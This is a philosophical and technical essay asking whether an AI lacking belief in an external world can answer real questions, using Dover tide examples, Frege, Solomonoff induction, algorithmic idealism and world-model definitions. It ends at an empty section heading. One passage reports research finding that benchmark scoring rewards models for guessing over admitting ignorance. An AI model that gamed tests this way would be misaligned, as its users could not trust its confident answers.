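# Can an AI that does not believe in an external world answer questions about the real one?

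## What would it mean for an AI to lack belief in an external world?

Belief in an external world is the belief that something exists independently of one's own mind and perceptions. Nearly everyone holds this belief, almost always without stating it. Philosophers have argued at least since René Descartes's *Meditations* of 1641 about whether anyone can know it is true. For an AI, the first question is whether the system holds the belief at all. It might lack the belief by accident, and some proposals for oracles (AI systems built only to answer questions) would limit the system's beliefs on purpose.

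An AI could lack belief in an external world in several ways that have little in common. We can distinguish them by imagining four systems that are each asked "When is the next high tide at Dover?", a question with a definite, checkable answer.

A *text-only system* has no world model, meaning no internal structure that mirrors the state or workings of something outside it and that it uses to produce its outputs. It stores which strings of characters tend to follow which. If someone asks when high water is at Dover, it prints a time such as "11:42" because strings like that tend to follow questions about tides. It lacks belief in the sea in the same way a phrasebook does. High water at Dover comes roughly every twelve and a half hours, so a time picked at random from the next half-day will fall within half an hour of the right one about 8% of the time. The system will do better if its stored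 text happens to include an exchange about that date.

An *uncommitted system* contains a working model of the tide that includes the positions of the Moon and Sun, the shape of the seabed in the Channel, the harbour, and equations for how the water moves. It runs the model forward and outputs 11:42. Nothing in the system represents whether the Moon, the Channel or Dover exists, so it neither believes nor doubts that they do, and no step of the calculation requires it to.

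A *disbelieving system* may run the same equations and reach the same 11:42, but it believes that the equations don't describe a real tide. It might believe that nothing exists apart from itself, so that "Dover" names only a pattern in its own inputs. Or it might believe that its surroundings are simulated, and that somebody's computer produces the harbour, the tide and the person asking. Strictly speaking, a system with this second belief still believes in an external world, since the computer would exist independently of it, and denies only that the external world contains this harbour. With either belief, the system could print 11:42, reply that there is no tide, or print an arbitrary time because it believes no real ship will run aground.

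An *unlocated system* models the world, and may fully believe in it, but does not represent its own place there. It can list every high tide at Dover for the rest of the century and still be unable to give the next one, because "next" means next after the moment of asking, and the system has no information about when that is. A clock would solve this problem, but it would not help the disbelieving system, which could read the time correctly and still regard the clock as unreal.

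None of these systems is the sceptic described in philosophy textbooks. That sceptic argues that we know there is an external world only if our experience lets us tell the real world from a dream or a simulation, that it does not, and that we therefore do not know there is one (Van Cleave, *External world skepticism*). The sceptic does not claim that we are dreaming, and a person can accept the whole argument and still believe in an external world. The disbelieving system does claim that there is no external world, and the uncommitted system may never have encountered the argument. Van Cleave also reports Ludwig Wittgenstein's reply that propositions like "this is my hand" are not things we know but things we act on, as when we take hold of a towel without first wondering whether it is there. If Wittgenstein was right, much of the human belief in an external world consists in how people behave,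 so looking for a stored sentence such as "the world exists" is a poor way to find out whether a machine shares that belief.

### Content and attitude

The uncommitted and disbelieving systems can have all the same numbers and equations as a system that believes in Dover. Philosophers distinguish the content of a thought, which is how it represents things as being, from the attitude a thinker takes to it, such as believing, denying, supposing or wondering about it. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, observed that one proposition can be affirmed, doubted or put as a question and "does not thereby become a different proposition".

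A programmer could not turn an uncommitted model into a belief by adding the entry "exists: yes" next to the entry for the harbour's depth. An argument of Kant's in *The Critique of Pure Reason* shows why. Kant was attacking the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from the concept of a perfect being. He replied that existence is not a "real predicate", a feature that could enlarge the concept of a thing. A hundred real thalers (Prussian coins, "dollars" in the English version) make a difference to my wealth, but they contain no more than a hundred possible ones. If they contained more, my concept of a hundred thalers would fall short of the coins and so would not be a concept of exactly those coins. To say that the coins exist is to posit them with all the features the concept already gives them.

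Someone who thinks existence is a feature will answer that the real thalers do have one more feature, and that Kant has assumed what he set out to prove. Proops (2013) grants that the thaler argument may look question-begging, but defends it as successful against Leibniz, whom he takes to be its only target. The point about the tide model requires much less than Kant's full thesis, because the calculation still gives 11:42 whether we write "exists" or "does not exist" beside every item in the model.

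The German logician Gottlob Frege extended the point from existence to truth. In the symbolic notation of 1879 that opens *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1952), he put a horizontal stroke before a content and added a small vertical stroke at its left end to show that the author judges the content true. With both strokes, the formula for "unlike magnetic poles attract one another" expresses a judgment. Without the vertical stroke, it only presents the idea, and the reader may draw consequences from it and test it. In a later essay, "Negation", Frege defended the distinction by considering questions. Anyone who understands the question whether bovine tuberculosis can pass to humans has grasped a thought. If grasping it meant judging it true, asking the question would answer it. So "to grasp a thought is not yet to judge", and years of research may lie between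 the two. In an unpublished piece of 1897, included in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he described judging as inwardly recognising that a thought is true, and asserting as communicating that recognition.

Adding the word "true" to a content does not turn it into a judgment either. Frege noted that an actor who says "The thought that 5 is a prime number is true" on stage has expressed only a thought, the same one as "5 is a prime number". This also applies to claims of existence, because Frege counted the circumstance of there being houses as a possible content of judgment. A thinker can therefore grasp "There is a harbour at Dover" or "There is an external world" without judging it to be true. A system could hold the second sentence in memory, and produce it on request, without believing it. From here on, "believing" a sentence means treating it as true when reasoning,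 answering and acting. Kant, too, looked outside the concept for what existence claims require. For perceivable things, he thought we have to connect the object by empirical laws to something we perceive.

A system can reason about a situation without judging that the situation is actual. In his late essay "Negation", Frege held that nothing follows from a false thought by itself, but that a false or undecided thought can be part of a true one. A juror may accept that the accused is innocent of a murder if he was in Rome when it happened, with no opinion on where he was. The juror grasps three thoughts (the two clauses and the whole) but judges only the whole to be true. An uncommitted system's calculation can take the same form: if there is a Channel of this shape, under a Moon in this position, then the water peaks at 11:42. Such a system may believe the conditional while merely supposing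 its first clause, so "uncommitted" need not mean free of every belief. But it has not applied the model to the actual world, the one among all describable worlds in which somebody is asking about Dover. Frege recognised only one world at which a thought could be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts his view for philosophers who speak of many possible worlds: to judge something is to take it to be true at the actual one.

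### True answers, beliefs and knowledge

The answer "11:42" corresponds to the world if the next high tide at Dover is at 11:42. This requires "Dover" to refer to the town, "next" to be counted from the moment of asking, and the water to peak at the stated time. Frege objected to defining truth as this kind of agreement with reality. To apply the definition, we would have to decide whether an idea agrees with reality, which means deciding whether it is *true* that it agrees, so the definition is circular. His objection doesn't rule out correspondence as a description of what a correct answer achieves, and a harbour master with a tide gauge can check for it without defining truth.

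The harbour master's check does not show how the AI arrived at its answer. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a model that has not learned someone's birthday and guesses "September 10", which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Most tests count only right answers, so they reward guessing over saying "I don't know". OpenAI compared two of its models from that year on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A test that counted only right answers would score the two almost equally, despite the large difference in how often they declined to answer.

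Even a true belief may fall short of knowledge. Van Cleave asks his students about a person who dreams of being in Pensacola, believes it in the dream, and happens to be asleep in Pensacola. Most philosophers would deny that the dreamer's true belief is knowledge, since the dream would have been the same in Ohio. A disbelieving system that prints the right tide time differs from the dreamer because it does not even believe its answer.

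### Language models, finetuning and probes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this more than a thought experiment. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) briefly describe how they work in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It transforms these lists through a long series of steps called layers, in which information from earlier tokens flows to later ones. It then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a passage, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

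In pre-training, the main phase of training, developers give the model the opening of a real passage and have it predict the next token. They then adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. As OpenAI points out, the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling follows regular patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. An arbitrary fact that the text rarely mentions, such as a particular pet's birthday, follows no pattern, so the model produces a plausible answer that is often wrong. Truth may still play a part in the process. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal, as humans do although natural selection favoured reproduction. Whether anything in a language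 model counts as belief remains in dispute.

Pre-training produces a base model. Finetuning trains that model further on a smaller body of material, changing the same weights that pre-training set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model finetuned on a large set of radiological images. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward some outputs and penalise others. Sometimes the reward depends on what human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can depend on whether the answer is correct, so some truth labels do enter training at this stage.

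Since a model's outputs reveal so little about what lies behind them, researchers also look at its internal activity with an instrument called a probe. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the name for simple classifiers that they trained separately from the network under study, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts. The usual form, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes out, is

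$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where *h* is the list of numbers that the model produces at some layer, *W* and *b* are a set of weights and an offset that the researcher fits to labelled examples, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. For a truth probe the examples are statements that the researcher has marked true or false. The probe never receives the statement itself. It has to tell true from false using the model's activity alone, rather as one might try to tell from a brain scan whether a person believes what they are hearing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe of this kind that Bürger and colleagues built in 2024. Working from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model, and after some preliminary processing of the activity, it classified clear-cut true and false statements that it had not met in training with 94% accuracy.

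A result like that shows that information about truth is available in the network at that point, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* and *What do your logits know?* (2026) both stress this distinction. Probes have even recovered the correct answer from models that were giving a false one. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to alter the internal activity and see whether the output changes. A poor probe score doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because a linear probe, the kind in the formula, can miss information that a more flexible probe recovers.

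The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies truth in the researcher's examples. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods for reading beliefs out of language models and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. Better methods have followed, but even an accurate probe might not distinguish the four imagined systems. A truth probe fitted to the uncommitted system might well separate "high water at Dover is at 11:42" from "high water at Dover is at 3:15", because the system's model favours one over the other. The same probe might do equally well on the disbelieving system, and on one that firmly believes Dover exists.

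## How can a system that only predicts its inputs give true answers?

The Moon, the Sun and the seabed of the Channel shape any accurate record of the tide at Dover. A programmer who fits a predictor to that record is therefore indirectly fitting it to the Moon, the Sun and the seabed. The predictor may treat the symbols in the record as meaningless, as part of a novel or as patterns in its own mind. The best forecast of the next symbol is the same in each case, because the symbols follow one another in the same order.

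Suppose a harbour master writes H at every high water and L at every low water, and someone feeds the first eight entries, HLHLHLHL, to a predictor with two hypotheses. Under "alternates", the string starts with H and switches every time. Under "fair coin", each symbol is H or L with probability one half. The predictor starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. It then applies Bayes' rule: multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability it gave to the data, and rescale so that the results add up to one. "Alternates" gave these eight symbols probability 1 and "fair coin" gave them 1/256, so

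$$P(\text{alternates} \mid HLHLHLHL) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{1}{256}} = \frac{256}{257}.$$

The next symbol is certain to be H if the string alternates, and has a 50% chance of being H if a coin produces the string. The predictor therefore assigns H a probability of 256/257 plus half of 1/257, or about 99.8%.

Neither hypothesis includes the sea. The forecast comes true because the water rises and falls in turn and the harbour master recorded what it did. If the harbour master had made up the entries, alternating out of habit, the predictor would have reached the same 99.8% and been just as right about the next entry, even though that entry had nothing to do with the water.

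Two hypotheses are also too few. If engineers close a barrier across the harbour and the harbour master writes L twice in a row, the probability of "alternates" drops to zero. The predictor will then forecast 50% forever, even after the barrier opens and the tides resume. To recover, it would need a hypothesis like "alternates, except while the barrier is closed", and nobody can list in advance every pattern a record might contain.

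### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed to use every pattern that a computer can produce. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the method for readers outside the field. It needs a universal Turing machine *U*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and so is the record of observations, *x*. A program *p* counts as a live hypothesis if its output begins with *x*, whatever it prints afterwards. Its weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a ten-bit program weighs 1/1024 and an eleven-bit program half as much. The weights of all the live programs add up to

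$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)},$$

where *x\** stands for any output that starts with *x*. The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would no longer print *x* if we cut any bits off the end. The predicted probability that the next bit is *b* is then

$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}.$$

Of all the weight on programs that have printed the whole record so far, this is the share on programs that print *b* next. It is the same calculation as in the tide example with a far longer list of hypotheses, and each new observation strikes out the programs that printed something else. (Some programs print *x* and then nothing more, so the shares for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, and a further rescaling corrects this.)

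Rathmanner and Hutter derive the preference for short programs from treating all programs alike. They give every program of some great length the same probability. A short program can be padded to that length in many ways, since the machine ignores the padding, and a program one bit shorter can be padded in twice as many ways. Short programs therefore have more of the total probability. *M*(*x*) is also the chance that the machine prints *x* if we choose each bit of its input by tossing a coin.

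Each of these programs is deterministic, but the method can still learn a process that involves chance, because mixing definite possibilities produces probabilities. For example, someone might be 60% sure that the cat is behind the first of two doors and the dog behind the second, and 40% sure that they are the other way round. Rathmanner and Hutter report that a weighted mixture of all computable chance processes gives the same *M*, up to a constant factor.

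The main theorem limits how wrong the predictor can be in total. Take a record that some program of length *K* really does generate. That program is on the list and no observation ever strikes it out, so *M*(*x*) can never fall below 2 to the minus *K*, however long the record grows. But *M*(*x*) is also at most the product of all the probabilities that the predictor gave, one after another, to the bits that actually came. An endless product of numbers below one can stay above a fixed floor only if the numbers approach one quickly. Taking logarithms gives

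$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr) \le K \ln 2,$$

where the left side adds up, over the whole infinite future, how far each prediction fell short of certainty. The tide predictor obeys the same rule. "Alternates" started with a weight of 1/2, as if it were one bit long, so if the tides alternate for ever the shortfalls cannot add up to more than ln 2, or 0.69. They come to about 0.63.

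When the true process *μ* involves chance, the theorem limits the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities. This sum stays below *K*(*μ*) ln 2 plus a constant, where *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program for *μ*. Solomonoff published a bound of this kind fourteen years after the original theory, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls it the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. Hutter proved in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* that the average number of wrong predictions soon approaches that of the best predictor that already knows *μ*.

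These proofs assume that a computable process generates the record. Rathmanner and Hutter think this is a very weak assumption, since every known physical system seems to be computable. The proofs require only that the program for the true process be on the list with some weight. They assume nothing about what the predictor takes the record to be.

Nobody can build the predictor, however. To calculate *M*(*x*) exactly, we would have to know whether each program ever prints *x*. Some programs run for ever without printing it, and no general procedure can identify them all. As we run more programs for longer, our estimate of *M*(*x*) will rise towards the true value, but we will never know how far below it we still are.

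Language models are rough approximations of Solomonoff's predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) builds on an explanation by Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024). If a network is trained to predict sequences from many different sources, and training succeeds perfectly, it will give the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture of those sources, each weighted by how often it came up in training. If the sources were all computable processes, with the simple ones more common in the right proportion, the result would be Solomonoff's predictor.

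### Does such a predictor believe only in itself?

A Solomonoff predictor receives a single string and predicts how it will continue. Mergimio H. Doefevmil argued in a forum post, *Solomonoff's solipsism*, that it must therefore give probability one to solipsism, the view that nothing exists beyond one's own mind. According to the post, the predictor spreads all its probability over world models that are one-dimensional sequences of states, in which every state has exactly one successor. A world with an ocean and other people does not fit on a single line of states, so it gets no probability.

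Doefevmil later added a note limiting the argument to deterministic computing. A nondeterministic machine is a theoretical computer that may have several permitted next steps at once, so its history branches, and Doefevmil thought this would allow for a larger world. The correction doesn't help, because an ordinary computer can work through the branches one after another. As one reader pointed out, the two kinds of machine can compute exactly the same functions.

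Several readers noticed a different fault in the original argument, a confusion between what a program prints and what it computes. A program can contain the laws of a universe, run them through 13.7 billion years of history, find one observer with one set of senses, and print only the signal from those senses. It computes oceans and other people even though its output is a single line of bits. Such a program is long, so its weight is small but not zero. One reader imagined a program with simple laws and an eternal universe that predicts the string will soon stop, because the camera supplying it is about to fail. Another observed that the predictor cannot model itself, which is almost the opposite of solipsism. The predictor is uncomputable, so no program on its list can calculate its predictions.

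Doefevmil replied that the larger reality is "an extra add-on" found nowhere in Solomonoff's original theory. This fails as a defence of probability one, because the theory's list of programs always included ones that compute whole worlds. But the reply is right about the formula, which uses only a program's length and output. Suppose one program simulates the Channel and prints the readings of a tide gauge, and another, ten bits longer, prints the same readings for ever without simulating the Channel. The first will always have 1,024 times the weight of the second, but reversing the ratio would not change the forecast.

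Someone could add up the weights of all the programs that simulate an ocean and call the total the predictor's confidence in the ocean, but they would need a test for which computations count as simulating an ocean. Solomonoff's theory has no such test. The predictor never does this sum, so it does not assign a probability to solipsism. It resembles the uncommitted system, which computes 11:42 without representing whether Dover exists. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this on the practical ground that good decisions depend only on the predictions, not on the models behind them. One reader of the post suspected that in a universe with computable rules, a general model of the universe plus a short "you are here" would be close to the shortest program. If so, good predictors will tend to contain models of the world, and researchers can look for such models inside trained networks.

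### Algorithmic idealism

The physicist Markus Müller has proposed a law of nature based on Solomonoff's predictor. *Law without law* (Müller 2017) starts from the question "What will I see next?" Physics usually answers this by working out where we are in the world, then calculating how the world will change and what will therefore happen to us. Müller instead starts without assuming a world and tries to derive one. He now calls this approach algorithmic idealism.

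Müller's theory rests on two postulates. The first is that an observer at any moment is completely described by a "self state", an abstract pattern covering all current experience and memory, conscious or not. A brain may encode this pattern, but the observer is the pattern itself, which has no location. The second postulate is that one self state follows another by chance, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would give. These probabilities are meant to be objective, not anyone's beliefs. Müller gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table, which has a large chance of falling next even though it is too simple to expect anything.

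To prove theorems, Müller needs a more exact version, which he calls the bit model. A self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s that gains one bit at each step. If the current string is *x*, the chance that the next bit is *b* is the rescaled form of Solomonoff's *M*(*b* | *x*). These probabilities depend on the choice of universal machine, because different machines assign different lengths to the same program. Müller therefore counts as predictions of the theory only those that are the same for every machine.

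McQueen and Müller (2026) state the result most clearly in *Realism about the external world*. For any computable process *μ*, such as the one by which a lawful world would feed bits to an observer inside it, there is a probability of at least 2 to the minus *K*(*μ*) that the observer's chances under the bit model approach those of *μ* as the bits accumulate. By Solomonoff's theorem, a predictor will come to match a world that generates its bits. Müller's theorem covers the reverse case, in which the predictor's own probabilities generate the bits and there is some chance that they will settle into the pattern of a world. If they do, the observer can from then on explain its experiences by that world's laws. The guaranteed minimum chance of this is larger for simpler worlds.

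That guarantee is a minimum for each world taken separately, and for a process that takes 100 bits to specify, it is only about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The theorem does not give the overall probability that an observer will end up in some lawful world.

A second theorem concerns other people. Suppose you have settled into such a world and see a friend there. Your world's laws give a probability that you will see her watch the sun rise tomorrow. Her self state gives a probability that she will experience a sunrise. For a realist these are trivially the same, but Müller has to prove that they agree. He shows that they approximately agree if her self state contains much more information than it takes to specify how your world makes it change. If it contains too little, you may see one thing happen to her while she probably experiences another. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller uses this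 theorem to answer the charge of solipsism. He holds that all self states exist as mathematical objects and that there is no fact about how many observers there are, so the theory cannot imply that there is only one. He also says that the external world is real but not fundamental.

In the August 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), Sienicki admits that the first version claimed too much for Müller's theory. The revision separates the theorems from the ambitions and finds that the theorems hold only for the bit model. In that model an observer never forgets anything, because its whole past stays in the string. Müller has not yet found a version that keeps the theorems and lets observers forget, as people constantly do. Sienicki also points out that Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes the source of our observations is computable and cannot show that it is.

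McQueen, a realist, asks what the probabilities are probabilities *of*. If a self moves from one string to the next like a soul changing bodies, it leaves behind strings with no self in them, and your friend might be one of those. If a self is only a bundle of connected states, something has to connect them, and McQueen thinks that only a physical world could. Müller replies that physicists use the probabilities of quantum theory very successfully even though they disagree about what those probabilities mean. He concedes that the comparison is limited. Physicists can repeat a quantum experiment thousands of times and compare results, but nobody else can check what you will experience next.

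The two also disagree about Boltzmann brains, which are brains with false memories that random fluctuations of matter would briefly assemble. In some cosmological models they vastly outnumber ordinary brains, which seems to imply that you are probably one and about to dissolve. Müller answers that you are the pattern all these brains share, and that induction from that pattern predicts that your ordinary experience will continue, however many Boltzmann brains there are. McQueen objects that if the insect's state contains traces of the table's edge, a Boltzmann brain's state should contain traces of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable. Müller responds that random surroundings have almost no correlation with the brain, so its state contains hardly any traces of them. Both agree that Müller still has to explain how an agent should predict when it can inspect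 only part of its own state.

An AI that adopted algorithmic idealism would deny that the sea at Dover is a fundamental part of reality. It would still have good reason to use the ordinary tide equations, because the theory implies that they will work. Müller says that replacing them in practice with algorithmic probability would be a very bad idea.

### Changed conditions and missing information

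A predictor fitted to a record does well for as long as the process behind the record continues. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that there is no general way to know how far the future will resemble the past. They describe the consequences with a second bound, on the errors still to come after *n* observations:

$$\text{expected future error} \le \bigl(K(\mu \mid x_{1:n}) + K(n)\bigr)\ln 2 + O(1).$$

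The important term, *K*(*μ* | *x*<sub>1:*n*</sub>), is the number of bits needed to specify the true process given the record so far. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that repeatedly sends the same complicated picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. Before the first copy arrives, the bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors. After one copy it allows very few, because a short program can repeat a picture that is already in the record. If the source is going to switch to something unrelated, the first copy hardly lowers the bound. Solomonoff's predictor would still eventually recover, since the true program includes the switch and has had some weight from the start.

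A trained network has no such guarantee, because it only approximates the ideal. Li and Teng measure the gap as the average number of extra bits of prediction loss the network has compared with the perfect mixture. A small gap does little harm on average across the sources in the training mix, but the harm in a single rare source can be as large as the gap divided by that source's share of the mix.

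Li and Teng's proof constructs a predictor that is perfect except after one unusual opening, when it outputs coin-flip probabilities for a long stretch. If that opening occurs once in a million sequences, 10,000 useless predictions after it add at most 0.01 bits to the average loss, so they would barely show up in a test on typical data. In an environment where every sequence starts that way, the predictor assigns a probability of one half to each of 10,000 outcomes that are certain. A predictor trained on ordinary tides could fail like this in the week the barrier closes. Li and Teng see their results as a reason to finetune on, or generate, extra examples of important but rare cases.

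Even under unchanged conditions, a system can answer only questions that its record has information about. The string HLHLHLHL shows which kind of tide comes next, but it contains no clock times, so no method could extract 11:42 from it. OpenAI's example of a stranger's birthday is similar, since nothing else in a model's training text determines the date. A longer record may include the missing facts, but it will also include other people's mistakes. If the tide tables in a model's training text all share a misprint, the best prediction for the next table repeats it.

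No further input could settle some other questions, such as whether the tide gauge's readings come from a sea or a flawless simulation of one. (An imperfect simulation is different, because a predictor that gives weight to one may predict that its inputs will change.) If two programs print the same string for ever, the ratio of their weights never changes. That ratio depends on the lengths of the programs, which depend on which universal machine we chose. Müller notes that by choosing the machine we can give the next bit almost any probability we like. A long enough record makes the choice unimportant for predicting bits that do arrive, but the predictor's answer to a question on which no bit will ever bear would always depend on the machine.

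## Do correct answers require a model of the world?

A list of stored answers is enough for a narrow set of questions. A printed tide table gives the time of high water at Dover but contains no model of the sea, and a machine could answer the same question by looking up the date in a stored copy. High water comes about 70,000 times in a century, so a list covering a century would fit easily on a phone.

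The philosopher Ned Block extends this method to conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argues against a view of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine could reply sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

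A reply can be sensible without being true. The machine could give correct answers only if its programmers knew them in advance, and Block concedes that it could not discuss recent events unless the programmers kept updating its list.

### How long would the list be?

Block quotes an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words. If only 10<sup>15</sup> of them mean anything, and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

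$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}.$$

Block also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The count then depends only on the judge's fifty sentences and falls to 10<sup>750</sup>, which is still far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted about 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> possible messages of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words. The observable universe has room for only about 2 × 10<sup>185</sup> cubes one Planck length across, a length far smaller than a proton. Shieber (2014), in *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, worked out how long a memorising machine could keep answering, given the size of its store and the physical limits on storing and moving information. His answer, reported in the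 blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), is a few seconds at most.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is right, because he was refuting a definition of intelligence, and one possible exception is enough for that. But actual machines have a limited size. A language model with eight billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 10<sup>11</sup> bits. If it replies sensibly to whatever people type, it cannot be retrieving whole conversations. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) also deny that language models are literally machines of Block's kind. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

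Such a system has to compress, which means working out its answers from something much shorter than a list of them. The tide equations do this for Dover, replacing the 70,000 entries with a few dozen numbers. But a program can be short without modelling anything. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which Block discusses, imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about him. ELIZA fooled people in short conversations, though it had no representation of fathers. McDermott argues that tricks like these would hardly shrink Block's list, and that shrinking it enough would require serious research on how people use knowledge in conversation. His argument is a judgement about what programmers have managed so far, so it doesn't rule out that a large enough collection of tricks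 could succeed.

### The good regulator theorem

A theorem from 1970 appears to prove that success requires a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which act on a system to control what happens. They counted a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Their measure of unpredictability is the entropy

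$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log p(z),$$

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. The entropy is zero when the same outcome occurs every time.

Suppose that in some state of the system, a best-possible regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. We could then shift a little probability from one action to the other to make the likelier outcome even likelier. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not the best possible. Therefore, all the actions a best-possible regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one and discard the rest. The simplified regulator takes exactly one action in each state, which makes its actions a function of the system's states. Conant and Ashby call it a model only in this sense.

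Suppose gates protect Dover harbour from flooding. The sea may be low, high or surging, and the harbour floods only if the gates are open during a surge. A gatekeeper who closes the gates in a surge and otherwise tosses a coin always keeps the harbour dry. Conant and Ashby allow for regulators like this, which are as good as any but needlessly complicated. If we remove the coin toss, we might get a gatekeeper who opens the gates except in a surge. We might equally get one who always keeps them closed, which also prevents flooding, so gates that were stuck shut would qualify as a model of the sea.

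We can treat a question-answering system as a regulator whose actions are its answers and whose outcomes are "right" and "wrong". If it is always right, its answers are a function of the facts, but so are the entries in an accurate tide table. Success in the theorem means only that the outcome stays constant, so a system that was always wrong would count as equally successful.

John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, explains that the theorem proves less than its title claims. An optimal regulator with no unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on it, but it need not carry out the reconstruction. Wentworth's modified theorem adds a condition under which the regulator must build an internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, observe that artificial-life research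 has produced many systems that perform tasks without an apparent model. Their own version of the theorem concerns how an observer can interpret a successful agent.

The argument for models is stronger when the system does not know the question in advance. Suppose it observes the harbour, keeps a record, and only then receives a question. If two states of the harbour call for different answers to even one possible question, the system needs a different record for each state, or it will get one of the answers wrong. The more varied the possible questions, the more states the record has to distinguish. But a video of the harbour could preserve all these differences without modelling the harbour, so a useful definition of a world model has to exclude mere copies of the input.

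### A definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a definition that researchers can test. Let *w* be a state of the world, *α*(*w*) the input that the network receives from it, and *f*<sub>1</sub>(*α*(*w*)) the network's internal activity partway through its calculation. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, *g* and *φ*, such that

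$$g\bigl(f_1(\alpha(w))\bigr) = \varphi(w).$$

Here *φ* summarises the world directly, and *g* computes the same summary from the network's activity. The summary can leave out almost everything. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it might contain only the robot's position on a floor plan.

Their worked example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Radford's team found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Here *g* reads that neuron's value, and *φ* is the reviewer's mood as a human labeller would judge it.

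Both functions have to be simple, because a complicated enough *g* could do all the modelling itself. A function that only reads one neuron is about as simple as possible.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the input gives the same summary. A stored video of the harbour fails this condition because we could read the same information off the original just as easily. The mood neuron meets it as long as no single character of a review reveals the writer's mood.

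This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems that change smoothly according to fixed rules. If such a system has *n* dimensions, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity will usually contain a smoothly distorted copy of its whole state. If the water at Dover behaved like such a system, a list of water levels might already contain its full state, so finding that state inside a tide predictor would tell us little about what the predictor had learned.

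A network's world model is *emergent* if we cannot read it as simply from the output as from the network's internal state. Radford's team found a mood signal inside a network they had trained to predict characters. The signal would have been no surprise if they had trained the network to rate reviews, but the task they used did not specify one.

A world model is *causal* if it affects what the network does. The network wrote negative reviews when Radford's team held the neuron at zero and positive reviews when they held it at one. The neuron does not determine each character, so the world model is not causally complete. Li and colleagues note that a later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, with unclear results.

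Finally, a world model may be *local*, holding only for some inputs. A language model might track objects in one narrow type of story and do nothing similar elsewhere. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. They also accept approximate matches, so a network can satisfy the definition and still rely partly on rules of thumb. But accuracy alone is not enough, so they would not credit a program with a model of tic-tac-toe if it looked up every position in a table.

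### Othello boards, places and dates

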